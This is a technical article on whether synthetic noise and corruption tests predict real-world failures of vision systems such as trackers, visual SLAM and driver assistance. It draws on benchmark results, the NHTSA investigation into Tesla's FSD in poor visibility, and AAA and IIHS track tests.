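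Nagy and colleagues reduced the drift by adding the variance of the detector's errors to $R$, which lowers the gain. They report that this improved HOTA, a score that combines detection and matching, by 4.8% with one of the detectors. Their result gives some support to modeling position errors in single frames as Gaussian noise. But a histogram pools errors from many cars and frames, so it cannot show how long an error lasts. A test that draws new noise in every frame might not reproduce the drift.

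### Why bursts of missed detections matter so much

Timing matters much more for missed detections. Suppose a detector misses an object in 10% of frames, the tracker deletes a track after five misses in a row, and the video runs at 30 frames a second.

If the misses are independent, a fatal run starts whenever one successful detection is followed by five misses. The probability of this at any given frame is

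$$0.9 \times 0.1^5 = 0.000009,$$

or once in about 111,000 frames. At 30 frames a second, the tracker loses the object about once an hour.

Now suppose the misses come in bursts that last ten frames on average, so each missed frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. To keep the overall miss rate at 10%, the gaps between bursts must average 90 frames, so a new burst begins every 100 frames on average. The chance that a burst continues for four more frames after the first miss, and so reaches five, is $0.9^4$, or 66%. The tracker therefore deletes the track once every $100/0.656 = 152$ frames on average, or about every five seconds.

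The detector misses the same share of frames in both cases, but the tracker loses the object about 700 times as often. Bursts don't have to be long to cause this:

| Average length of a burst | Average time between deletions |
|---|---|
| 1.1 frames (independent misses) | 62 minutes |
| 2 frames | 11 seconds |
| 5 frames | 4 seconds |
| 10 frames | 5 seconds |
| 20 frames | 8 seconds |

(Very long bursts delete tracks less often because there are fewer of them, but each one leaves the object without a track for longer.)

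An engineer who tuned the deletion rule with independent misses would also choose badly. In that test, deleting a track after five misses already looks safe, so waiting for 16 misses, which would lose a track about once in 12 million years, seems pointless. But when misses come in bursts averaging ten frames, the longer wait raises the time between deletions from five seconds to 16 seconds.

Waiting longer would also prolong "ghost" tracks, which false detections can create for objects that do not exist. To choose a sensible limit, an engineer needs to know how long real misses last. Five frames last only a sixth of a second, and a dirty lens or a passing lorry can easily hide an object for longer than that.

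### Tests that add noise to the video

Researchers who test trackers with noisy video usually study single-object tracking, in which the tracker receives a box around the target in the first frame and has to find that target in the rest of the video. Many such trackers search only near the last known position, so one serious mistake can make them lose the target for all the remaining frames.

In *Tracking Noisy Targets*, Fiaz, Mahmood and Jung (2018) tested 19 trackers of this kind on OTB2015, a standard collection of 100 videos with about 59,000 frames. They added only Gaussian noise, at five levels with variances from 0.01 to 0.09. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, these variances correspond to $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.3, or about 25 to 77 grey levels. The main score was precision, the share of frames in which the target's predicted centre was within 20 pixels of its true centre.

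All 19 trackers got worse with noise, but by different amounts. CSRDCF's precision fell from 89.4% without noise to 79.2% at the highest level, and CNT's from 51.3% to 44.4%. Fiaz and colleagues describe CNT as much less affected by noise than the other trackers. It lost fewer percentage points than CSRDCF but a larger share of its original precision (13% against 11%), so whether it was less affected than CSRDCF depends on how one measures the loss.

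The noise also changed some rankings. On videos with cluttered backgrounds, the tracker ECO scored slightly higher than CSRDCF without noise (91.7% to 91.4%), but CSRDCF scored higher at a noise variance of 0.05. A test on clean video would therefore not have identified the best tracker for noisy video. Fiaz and colleagues did not compare these results with results on footage from a real noisy camera, and these trackers are all now old.

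Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions*, widened the test to 18 synthetic corruptions. They applied them at up to three severities to 193 videos, mostly filmed from drones, and tested 12 trackers. The score is roughly the average overlap between the predicted box and the true one, in percent. OSTrack, the best tracker on clean videos, fell from 69.3 to 56.0 when averaged over all the corruptions. The separate results vary widely:

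| Corruption | OSTrack | Average loss across the 12 trackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | – |
| Rain | 68.2 | 3% |
| Fog | 61.7 | 18% |
| Gaussian noise | 58.7 | 20% |
| Motion blur | 56.4 | 18% |
| Rain and Gaussian noise | 47.4 | 39% |
| Rain, defocus and Gaussian noise | 38.3 | 51% |
| Zoom blur | 20.4 | 68% |

Rain alone lowered OSTrack's score by 1.1 points and Gaussian noise alone lowered it by 10.6, but the two together lowered it by 21.9. That is almost twice the sum of the separate drops, assuming the software used the same strengths in the combined test. An engineer who tested rain and noise separately would have expected a score of about 58, when the actual score was 47.

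Across the 12 trackers, the published scores under Gaussian noise and in synthetic fog have a correlation of 0.88. But scores on clean videos predict the fog scores just as well (0.90), as in the comparison on driving videos. Scores under Gaussian noise have almost no correlation with scores under zoom blur, the most damaging corruption. One reason is that every tracker failed badly on zoom blur, scoring between 14 and 23, which left little difference to predict.

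Liu and colleagues applied each corruption from the first frame of a video to the last, so their test cannot show how well a tracker recovers once the view clears, such as after a second of glare. They also made no comparison with real rain, fog or sensor noise.

### Tests that remove detections and add false ones

Testers can also corrupt the list of detections instead of the video. This tests the tracker separately from the detector, but testers have to decide what a detector's mistakes look like.

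Ma and colleagues started with the correct boxes from CrowdTrack, a collection of crowded scenes filmed mostly with moving cameras. They kept each box independently with 80% probability. They then added Gaussian noise to the position and size of each remaining box, with a standard deviation of 5% of its width and height. Finally, they scattered false boxes at random over each frame, averaging 0.5, 2, 5 or 10.

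Most of the eight trackers' scores fell sharply. VisualRFS, which includes missed and false detections in its probability model, was the most stable as the number of false detections grew. But VisualRFS is based on random finite sets, and trackers of this kind usually assume that misses are independent and that the number of false detections follows a Poisson distribution. The test injected exactly these errors, so it may have favoured VisualRFS over trackers that would handle bursts of error better.

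The test also made false boxes unusually easy to recognise. Detectors give every box a confidence score. Ma and colleagues gave correct boxes scores from 0.7 to 1.0 and false ones scores from 0.3 to 0.6, so a tracker that ignored all boxes scoring below 0.65 would have removed every false box without losing a correct one. Real scores overlap because distant or partly hidden objects often get low scores and some false detections get high ones, as Nagy and colleagues point out.

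Ma and colleagues also compared eight trackers using eight real detectors, but on different videos. FairMOT kept its accuracy best when they changed the detector. VisualRFS was reliable, especially at keeping each object's identity, but other trackers often did better when the detections were good. To check the noise test directly, they would have to measure how often a real detector fails on the CrowdTrack videos, inject errors at the same rates, and compare the two results for each tracker.

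Phurtivilai, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFish3D*, ran a similar test on their fish tracker. They used a real detector on computer-rendered videos of 4 to 16 fish, filmed by three virtual cameras, so the detections already contained some errors. They then removed 5% to 40% of the detections, independently, and added false ones at the same rate.

Independent removal is especially mild for a system with several cameras. The tracker needs at least two cameras to locate a fish. If each of three cameras loses 10% of its detections independently, at least two still see the fish in

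$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 97.2\%$$

of frames, so the tracker loses its position in only 2.8%. If cloudy water made all three cameras miss the same fish at the same time, it would lose the position in 10% of frames.

The table shows the results, along with those for real zebrafish recordings with no added errors. MOTA, or multi-object tracking accuracy, is 100% minus missed objects, false objects and identity switches, each as a share of the number of true objects. An identity switch occurs when the tracker gives a fish a different identity. The counts are averages per recording.

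| Detections removed and false ones added | MOTA | Identity switches | Interrupted tracks | Frames between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 0.0 | 6.5 | 266 |
| 5% | 90.3% | 3.8 | 12.2 | 175 |
| 10% | 84.1% | 7.0 | 15.3 | 126 |
| 20% | 72.3% | 11.2 | 24.8 | 86 |
| 40% | 45.4% | 15.3 | 63.5 | 37 |
| Real zebrafish, none | 81.1% | 4.0 | 30.5 | 94 |

No single noise level reproduces the results on the real recordings. MOTA scores on the real recordings were about the same as on rendered ones with 10% to 20% noise, but identity switches matched the 5% level and interrupted tracks were between the 20% and 40% levels. An engineer who chose the noise level to match the real MOTA would therefore have overestimated identity switches and underestimated interruptions.

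Both cases involved roughly 4,000 fish positions per recording. But the real recordings came from only two cameras, so the tracker lost a fish's position whenever either camera missed it. They also showed different fish, and Phurtivilai and colleagues trained a separate version of the tracker for these recordings. These differences could explain the mismatch even if real misses were independent. To find out whether bursts contributed, researchers would need to record how many frames each real miss lasted.

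## Can the choice of synthetic test change which camera-tracking system looks best?

The choice of synthetic test can change which system looks best, at least for two learned systems in a 2026 comparison. One had lower error in most tests with simple image corruptions, but the other had lower error in every test with corruptions that take depth into account. These systems estimate the camera's own path rather than tracking objects in its view, so one early mistake can distort the rest of the estimated path.

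### How a system estimates a camera's path

Visual simultaneous localization and mapping, or visual SLAM, estimates a camera's path from its video while building a map of the surroundings. The system tracks points in the scene from frame to frame and calculates the camera movement and point positions that best fit where those points appear in the video.

Small errors add up as the camera moves, which engineers call drift. Many systems reduce drift through loop closure. When the camera returns to a place it has already seen, the system adjusts the estimated path so that both visits are at the same location.

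The usual score is the absolute pose error (APE). If $p_i$ is the camera's true position at moment $i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ is the estimate, then

$$\text{APE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p_i - S(\hat{p}_i)\rVert^2},$$

where $S$ shifts, rotates and rescales the whole estimated path to fit the true one as closely as possible. The rescaling is necessary because a single camera cannot distinguish a small scene nearby from a large one far away. If three positions are off by 3, 4 and 12 metres after this alignment, the APE is 7.5 metres. A car in traffic has no true path to align with, so its error at a given moment can be larger.

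### Three systems on one route

*Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) compared three systems that use one camera. ORB-SLAM2 (2017) finds distinctive points, such as corners, and uses them for tracking, loop closure and finding its place again after losing it. DROID-SLAM (2021) uses a neural network to estimate how the whole image moves, and repeatedly revises the entire path. DPVO (2023) follows only small patches of the image and has no loop closure. According to *Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?* (2026), DPVO uses the same network architecture as DROID-SLAM, so the two learned systems are closely related.

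For the synthetic tests, Thomas and colleagues used route 00 of KITTI, a long drive with several loops. They made 115 corrupted versions of it, with five severities of each corruption:

- 13 simple image corruptions, including Gaussian noise, brightness, contrast and JPEG compression
- seven "geometry-aware" corruptions, which use depth or the structure of the scene where it matters, such as fog, rain and low light
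- three compound corruptions: rain with contrast, fog with contrast, and brightness with contrast

Some runs were missing, so they compared DPVO and DROID-SLAM only where they had results for both:

| Type of corruption | Settings compared | DPVO had lower error | DROID-SLAM had lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 43 | 30 | 13 |
| Geometry-aware | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Compound | 15 | 1 | 14 |

An engineer would have chosen DPVO from the simple tests alone, but DROID-SLAM from the geometry-aware tests alone. The counts cover many corruptions, and Thomas and colleagues do not separately report how the two learned systems did under Gaussian noise. But the geometry-aware group includes a camera-noise corruption, and DROID-SLAM did better than DPVO under it at every available severity.

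The 33 wins are weaker evidence than they seem because they all come from the same drive. *Deep Patch Visual SLAM* (Lipson, Teed and Deng, 2024) lists errors of 92 metres for DROID-SLAM and 113 metres for DPVO on the clean video of this route. If DROID-SLAM had a similar lead in the 2026 runs, it would have won any test that harmed both systems equally. The geometry-aware results might then show only that DROID-SLAM suits this route better.

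DPVO's lead in most of the simple corruptions would still need an explanation. It led even at the mildest brightness setting, which changes the images only slightly, so something other than the corruptions may be part of the cause. For example, some of the corrupted videos contained fewer frames than the original, so the camera moved farther between frames.

Chance may also have affected the results. DPVO chooses its patches at random, so its results can differ between runs on the same video, and Thomas and colleagues ran each system once per setting. On clean video of another KITTI route, number 08, they found DROID-SLAM more accurate than DPVO. Lipson and colleagues list the opposite order, with errors of 162 metres for DROID-SLAM and 116 metres for DPVO.

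### Real rain, winter and evening light

Thomas and colleagues then ran the learned systems on recordings from 4Seasons, a collection of real drives in different weather and light. They matched one recording to each compound corruption and averaged the synthetic results over the five severities. The table shows which system had the lower error, and by how much:

| Synthetic test | Result | Real recording | Result |
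|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with contrast | DROID-SLAM by 17.96 m | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM by 16.40 m |
| Fog with contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.27 m | Cloudy winter morning | DROID-SLAM by 5.15 m |
| Brightness with contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.51 m | Cloudy evening | DPVO by 10.85 m |

The system that did best in the synthetic tests also did best in real rain and winter conditions, but not in the evening. Thomas and colleagues suggest that changing brightness and contrast across the whole image leaves out much of what affects real evening images, such as headlights, automatic exposure and camera noise.

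A more physically realistic test would not have predicted the evening result. DROID-SLAM also came out ahead under the geometry-aware low-light corruption, at every available severity, but DPVO came out ahead in the real evening. The simplest tests, which changed only brightness or only contrast, did put DPVO ahead. That may be luck, since the brightness corruption lightens images, as it did in the segmentation tests.

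Two matches out of three is also weak evidence that the compound tests work. DROID-SLAM did best in all three, so an engineer who always chose it without running any test would have been right just as often.

The real recordings and the synthetic tests used different drives and different cameras. Which of the two systems does better can change from route to route even in clear weather, so DROID-SLAM's lead on the rainy afternoon might come from the streets rather than the rain. To find out, researchers would need to drive the same route in rain and in clear weather, ideally several times. The earlier comparison of segmentation models had a milder version of the same weakness, but it included far more models.

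### No path or a wrong path

ORB-SLAM2 often failed by returning no usable path, while the learned systems DPVO and DROID-SLAM returned one in every synthetic run that Thomas and colleagues recorded.

| Type of corruption | ORB-SLAM2 runs with a usable path |
|---|---|
| Simple | 37 of 63 |
| Geometry-aware | 15 of 23 |
| Compound | 10 of 15 |

ORB-SLAM2 returned no usable path at any recorded severity of Gaussian noise, impulse noise or synthetic snow. Brightness changes and JPEG compression did much less harm. Noise can disrupt the fine patterns that the system uses to recognize points. It relies on those points both to track the camera and to find its place again after tracking fails, so it can lose both abilities at once.

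A test with Gaussian noise alone would therefore make ORB-SLAM2 look useless, even though it returned a path in about two thirds of the geometry-aware and compound runs. On clean video of this route, Lipson and colleagues list an error of 8 metres for ORB-SLAM2, less than a tenth of the error of either learned system.

ORB-SLAM3, the successor to ORB-SLAM2, did well in synthetic rain. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) tested it on 200 frames of another KITTI route. Rain of 200 millimetres an hour raised its error from 0.13 to 0.17 metres, and that of the learned system GigaSLAM from 0.27 to 0.79 metres. The comparison is uneven because ORB-SLAM3 had two cameras and GigaSLAM only one.

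The learned systems kept running, but their errors under geometry-aware and compound corruptions often exceeded 100 metres. Such unreported errors are harder to handle than a reported loss of tracking, which lets the vehicle slow down, stop or switch to other sensors. When a system keeps supplying positions, the route-planning software gets no warning that they are wrong.

Drift can also be hard to notice from moment to moment. Suppose a system misjudges one turn by two degrees and makes no other mistake. Every later step has the right length and the path looks smooth, but after another kilometre the estimate is 35 metres to the side of the true position.

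DPVO and DROID-SLAM calculate a confidence for each point or patch they match, but they are trained to use these values to improve the path, not to estimate how likely the whole path is to be right. If a corruption shifts most of the matches in the same direction, the matches will be consistent with one another and still produce a wrong path. Thomas and colleagues suggest combining several warning signs, such as disagreement between short-term and long-term estimates, and checking whether they predict drift.

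Older systems can return a wrong path instead of reporting a failure, and learned systems do not always keep going. On clean KITTI route 01, ORB-SLAM2 returned a path with an error of 518 metres in the 2026 study, although Lipson and colleagues list a failure for it on the same route. They also list failures for DROID-SLAM on two other routes.

Missing paths can also distort the average error. Suppose two systems each have an error of 10 metres in five easy tests. In five hard tests, the first returns no path and the second has an error of 100 metres. The average over the returned paths is 10 metres for the first system and 55 for the second, although they were equally accurate in every test where both returned a path. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by reporting the share of usable paths separately. *VIGS-SLAM* (2025) instead reports how often estimates fall within 5 or 10 centimetres of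 the truth, and gives a failed run a score of zero.

### When more corruption gives less error

In geometry-aware rain, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 metres at the lowest severity to 87.9 metres at the highest, although engineers usually expect error to rise with severity. DPVO's error stayed between 125.5 and 129.2 metres.

Heavier rain changed which parts of the image the system could use, but it probably did not make the task easier. A different set of points can lead to a different path, which may happen to be closer to the true one. With errors of about 100 metres and one run per severity, ordinary variation between runs could also explain much of the fall in error.

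Hefny and colleagues averaged three runs and still sometimes found slightly lower error with simulated damage than without it. On an indoor video, DROID-SLAM's error was 0.114 metres with an undamaged lens and 0.109 metres with the most severe simulated crack. With a dirty lens, the average time that ORB features, the type of point ORB-SLAM2 uses, stayed trackable rose from 106 to 121 frames, although the number of matched points fell from 207 to 115. The dirt probably hid more of the weak points, so the remaining points lasted longer on average.

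Performance can also fall unevenly when the only noise added is Gaussian. *ERA* (2026) tests a robot that searches simulated buildings for objects, and adds independent Gaussian errors to its measured distance and rotation after every action. These errors accumulate. For example, an error of 0.1 degrees per action grows to a typical heading error of 1.5 degrees after 225 actions. The robot's success rate did not fall steadily as the noise increased, and it kept 95% of its original success rate even when its estimated position was off by 0.96 metres on average at the end of a search.

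Performance can also collapse suddenly between two tested severities, so a few test points can't establish with certainty the shape of the error curve or where the collapse occurs. For ORB-SLAM3 in synthetic fog at night, Hefny and colleagues measured an error of 0.21 metres at a visibility of 50 metres and 30.26 metres at a visibility of 20 metres. A straight line between these points would predict an error of about 26 metres at a visibility of 24 metres, but the measured error was only 0.30 metres. At a visibility of 21 metres, it was 28.26 metres.

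### Noise tests on other kinds of motion estimation

Optical flow models estimate how far each pixel moves between two frames, and many SLAM systems rely on a similar calculation. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025), in *RobustSpring*, tested nine of these models on 20 synthetic corruptions. The score is the average change in a model's estimates, in pixels, when software corrupts the video:

| Model | Gaussian noise | Fog | Rain | Snow |
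|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 1.33 | 1.74 | 63.71 | 39.79 |
| SEA-RAFT | 1.49 | 1.20 | 16.73 | 8.54 |
| GMFlow | 4.70 | 0.80 | 8.60 | 3.60 |
| RAFT | 7.43 | 1.97 | 42.41 | 7.16 |

Of the nine models, FlowNet2 changed least under Gaussian noise and most in rain and snow. GMFlow ranked sixth under Gaussian noise but changed least in rain, fog and snow. The rank correlation between the models' scores under Gaussian noise and their scores in synthetic weather is −0.18 for rain, −0.30 for fog and −0.67 for snow. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the scores don't support choosing a model by its resistance to Gaussian noise.

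The score measures stability rather than accuracy, so a model that always gave the same answer would get a perfect score. Oei and colleagues report that results on their benchmark indicate robustness in real conditions, but that claim is about the benchmark as a whole, not Gaussian noise in particular.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction*, reached a more favourable conclusion about noise. They tested SLAM systems on computer-rendered indoor videos and found that errors under Gaussian noise correlated strongly with errors under other image corruptions. They therefore recommend Gaussian noise as one of several proxies for a larger set of tests.

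But all of those tests were synthetic, and the systems differed greatly even on clean video, where the error was 12 centimetres for iMAP and 0.45 centimetres for SplaTAM. Most mild corruptions would therefore leave these two in the same order. The advice also covers only corruptions of the colour image. The learned systems mostly performed well under these, while ORB-SLAM3 often lost track. When the camera moved fast, however, ORB-SLAM3 performed better than several learned systems.

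Xu and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the measurements of a depth sensor. This raised GO-SLAM's error from 0.46 to 3.78 centimetres, compared with 0.39 centimetres on clean video with no depth sensor. Removing some of the depth measurements did little harm, because the systems skipped the gaps. In one real dataset, 25% of the depth values were missing, compared with 0.39% in a widely used simulated one. An engineer who tested only with Gaussian noise would therefore have overestimated the harm from missing measurements, one of the most common faults of a real depth sensor.

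## What do failures on the road and on test tracks show?

In glare or fog, a car's perception model can perform badly without any warning to the driver. US regulators suspect that this happened in several crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that drives the car while a human supervises. A degradation curve shows how often a model is right, but not whether the car detects that its cameras have become unreliable. On test tracks, a pedestrian's clothing and water on the windscreen have also caused automatic braking to fail.

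None of this evidence comes from tests with Gaussian noise or from averages over synthetic corruptions, so it can't show whether either would have predicted the failures.

### The Tesla investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance. In October 2024, it opened an investigation, PE24031, in response to four of these reports. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes Teslas that crashed with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged after entering areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes*, Krisher (2024) reports that it happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, and that NHTSA had previously focused on whether Tesla drivers were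 paying attention but was now examining what the system itself could do.

In March 2026, NHTSA closed this first stage and opened a more detailed one, an engineering analysis numbered EA26002. Its opening notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers more crashes and more cars, and describes the suspected defect differently:

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
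|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Cars covered | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Suspected defect | Failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility | Failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The newer description concerns FSD's degradation detection system. Tesla developed it when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021, which left FSD dependent on cameras alone. The system is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and alert the driver.

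In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In each of the further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A tracker can lose a vehicle after a burst of missed detections, as in the earlier calculation, but it cannot start tracking a vehicle that the detector never detects.

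Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and started work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though an earlier alert could still have come too late to prevent them. When NHTSA closed the first stage, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The new stage also covers six more recent incidents that may be related.

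### Why an accuracy curve misses this failure

Suppose that in strong glare a perception model misses the vehicle ahead in 20% of scenes, and a separate monitor warns the driver in time in 90% of scenes. The most dangerous scenes are those with a miss and no warning. Their share is

$$P(\text{miss}) \times P(\text{no timely warning} \mid \text{miss}).$$

A perception model that is right in 80% of scenes and a monitor that gives a timely warning in 90% will both fail in 2% of scenes (0.2 × 0.1) if their failures are independent. But if the monitor fails only in scenes where the perception model also fails, both fail in 10% of scenes, five times as many. Each part's own success rate is the same in both cases, so an engineer can distinguish the two cases only by testing both parts on the same scenes.

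A perception model and the monitor that checks it are likely to fail at the same time if both use the same camera images. For example, the monitor might classify glare that hides a white lorry as ordinary bright sky.

The engineer could also add Gaussian noise to the images and plot how often the monitor raises an alarm. But a monitor could pass that test by detecting grain and still raise no alarm in fog, which adds almost no grain.

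The timing of an alarm matters too. Take a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour) that can slow down by 7 metres per second every second. It needs $25^2/(2 \times 7)$, or about 45 metres, to stop once the brakes are on. Suppose fog limits detection of a stationary vehicle to 60 metres:

| Who brakes | Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
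| The car | 0.3 seconds | 52 metres | Stops 8 metres short |
| The driver, after an alert | 1.5 seconds | 82 metres | Hits the vehicle at 63 kilometres an hour |

An alert that comes only when the car detects the obstacle is therefore too late for the driver. A monitor that recognises fog can warn the driver before any obstacle is within range, in time to slow down. Even a perfect score on obstacles within 60 metres would not show whether the car has such a monitor.

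### What NHTSA asked Tesla to provide

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, includes a request for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in strength, NHTSA wants each distance paired with a physical measure such as visibility range or fog density. With distances at several fog densities, an engineer could plot performance against fog density instead of the $\sigma$ of artificial noise. If Tesla has no comparable data, it must describe how it expects performance to change and why.

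In another request, NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to detect an obscured view after it first appears, how soon the driver gets an alert, and how much time then passes before FSD disengages. It also asks which conditions FSD cannot detect at all.

For two versions of the degradation detector, NHTSA asks for the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and cases where the detector correctly raised no alarm. Accuracy alone would be misleading, as it was for pedestrians in segmentation, because poor visibility is rare and a detector that never raised an alarm would nearly always be right.

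A sensitive monitor has the opposite problem of raising too many false alarms. Suppose it raises an alarm in 95% of minutes with poor visibility and 2% of minutes with good visibility. In 10,000 minutes of driving, 100 of them with poor visibility, it produces 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. About two thirds of the alarms are false, so drivers may learn to ignore them. With a stricter threshold, the monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more minutes of poor visibility.

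NHTSA asks about such trade-offs in any updates Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

NHTSA counts only conditions that the car cannot clear for itself. Wipers can deal with some rain, and headlights with some darkness, so the investigation is narrower than the weather benchmarks, which include ordinary rain and night driving. NHTSA is also looking at how Tesla described FSD to the public. In its letter, it quotes a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether this matches what the system has done in testing or use.

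### Radar and photon counting

Two of the requests concern Tesla's choice of sensors. NHTSA asks for everything related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had defended removing radar by writing that radar "reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

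A sensor can make results worse on average and still be valuable in rare conditions. Suppose that fog makes up 0.5% of driving and that two designs miss vehicles at these invented rates:

| Design | Clear weather | Fog | Average over all driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 0.1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Cameras and radar | 0.2% | 2% | 0.21% |

The camera-only design is slightly better on average but misses ten times as many vehicles in fog. Musk's argument may be correct for ordinary driving, but an average signal-to-noise ratio can't show which design is safer in poor visibility.

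NHTSA also asks about "direct photon counting", which Tesla described in April 2025 as a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If the method uses raw sensor values, as its name suggests, it could preserve detail that image processing would discard. It could not recover detail from pixels that the sun has driven to their maximum value, or reveal objects hidden by thick dust. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's test results and for an assessment of whether the method would have helped in each crash.

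### Tesla's reply and the limits of the crash record

Tesla had to answer by 12 August 2026. It asked for more time on eight of the requests, including those for test records, crash details and the "Radar Saves Us" material. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. The detection distances were still due on 12 August.

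As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a reply from Tesla to the July letter, a recall over this issue, or a notice closing the case. Tesla's answers may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of one earlier response, so NHTSA has no public version of it.

NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before a recall (FOX 13 Seattle, *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, 2026), but the analysis is not a finding that a defect exists.

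We also can't calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes without knowing how many miles FSD drove in poor visibility. The rate would be nine per million miles if it drove one million miles in those conditions, but 0.09 per million if it drove 100 million. NHTSA has asked for mileage by month, vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would not provide the mileage needed.

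The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) is part of a separate audit of numerous crashes that Tesla reported several months or more after they happened. In the investigation file, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 reported incidents and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight, so outsiders cannot check how many of these incidents involved poor visibility.

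The largest gap in the evidence on noise testing is that NHTSA's published documents do not show which noise tests Tesla ran, if any. Tesla may have run none, or it may have run some and found the weakness. FSD may also have done well under noise and then failed in glare, which would be direct evidence that the noise tests were a poor proxy. Tesla's test records could show which of these happened.

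A company that knows about a weakness can sometimes avoid the conditions that expose it. In October 2026, the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala reported that Tesla had moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 to 11 p.m. Musk said the main obstacle to longer hours was detecting animals in low light and low contrast, such as grey kittens on grey asphalt. A timetable can keep cars off the road after dark because nightfall is predictable, but a car has to detect unpredictable conditions, such as glare after a bend or a sudden cloud of dust, while driving.

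### Rain and reflective clothing on test tracks

Track tests are more realistic than tests with software noise and easier to control than tests on public roads. Engineers can repeat the same approach to the same target and change one condition at a time.

In 2021, the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested driver assistance in simulated rain. A nozzle above each car's windscreen sprayed it with water from a tank in the back, obscuring the camera's view. When the cars approached a stationary dummy vehicle, 17% of runs at 25 miles an hour and 33% of runs at 35 miles an hour ended in a collision. In the lane-keeping test, the cars left their lane in 69% of runs with simulated rain. Dirtying the windscreen with a mixture that imitated insects and mud had little effect.

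The higher collision rate at 35 miles an hour shows why the strength of a perturbation is not enough to predict a crash. Degradation curves based on single images don't account for speed, but braking from 35 takes about twice the distance it takes from 25, so a detection delay that is harmless at 25 can cause a collision at 35.

AAA also simulated rain, by spraying water onto the windshield. This did not reproduce the rain in the air between the car and its target, or the spray from other vehicles. The test may therefore have been easier than real rain in some ways, but it may also have been harder if the film of water was thicker than wipers normally leave.

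In 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, reported a test of automatic braking for pedestrians in the dark. Three cars drove at 25 miles an hour towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The researchers varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothing, which in some runs had reflective material like that on road workers' clothes. Across all outfits and lighting levels, a Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. These figures don't isolate the effect of reflective clothing, but IIHS also found that it could make the Honda and the Mazda less likely to brake.

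Reflective strips make a pedestrian easier for human drivers to see, so an engineer might not think to test them as a perturbation. They change only the pedestrian, a small part of the image, so raising $\sigma$ would never produce this case. The test covered only three cars, so it can't show how common the weakness is, but the Subaru, a production car, avoided the dummy in almost all of the same conditions.

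## How can a noise test be designed so that its result carries over?

A synthetic test is more likely to predict real failures if it simulates how the perturbation arises. The engineer has to decide where the noise enters the camera, how the perturbation varies with distance, what units to measure its severity in and how long it lasts. The engineer then has to check the test's predictions against real recordings, which requires more independent scenes than many test sets contain.

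The engineer first needs a list of the conditions that matter. *CV-HAZOP* adapts a hazard checklist from safety engineering to the data used for testing vision systems. Its developers tested six algorithms for stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras. The algorithms did clearly worse on the hazards the developers had found in two standard datasets than they did on average.

### Adding noise before the image processing

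A test that adds noise to the finished image skips the denoising, sharpening and compression that real sensor noise goes through. The test may be harder than real conditions, because the camera would have removed some of the noise, or easier, because the camera would also have removed some detail. *ILLRAW* (2026) points out that denoising can erase fine structures, particularly in dark areas and near overexposed ones.

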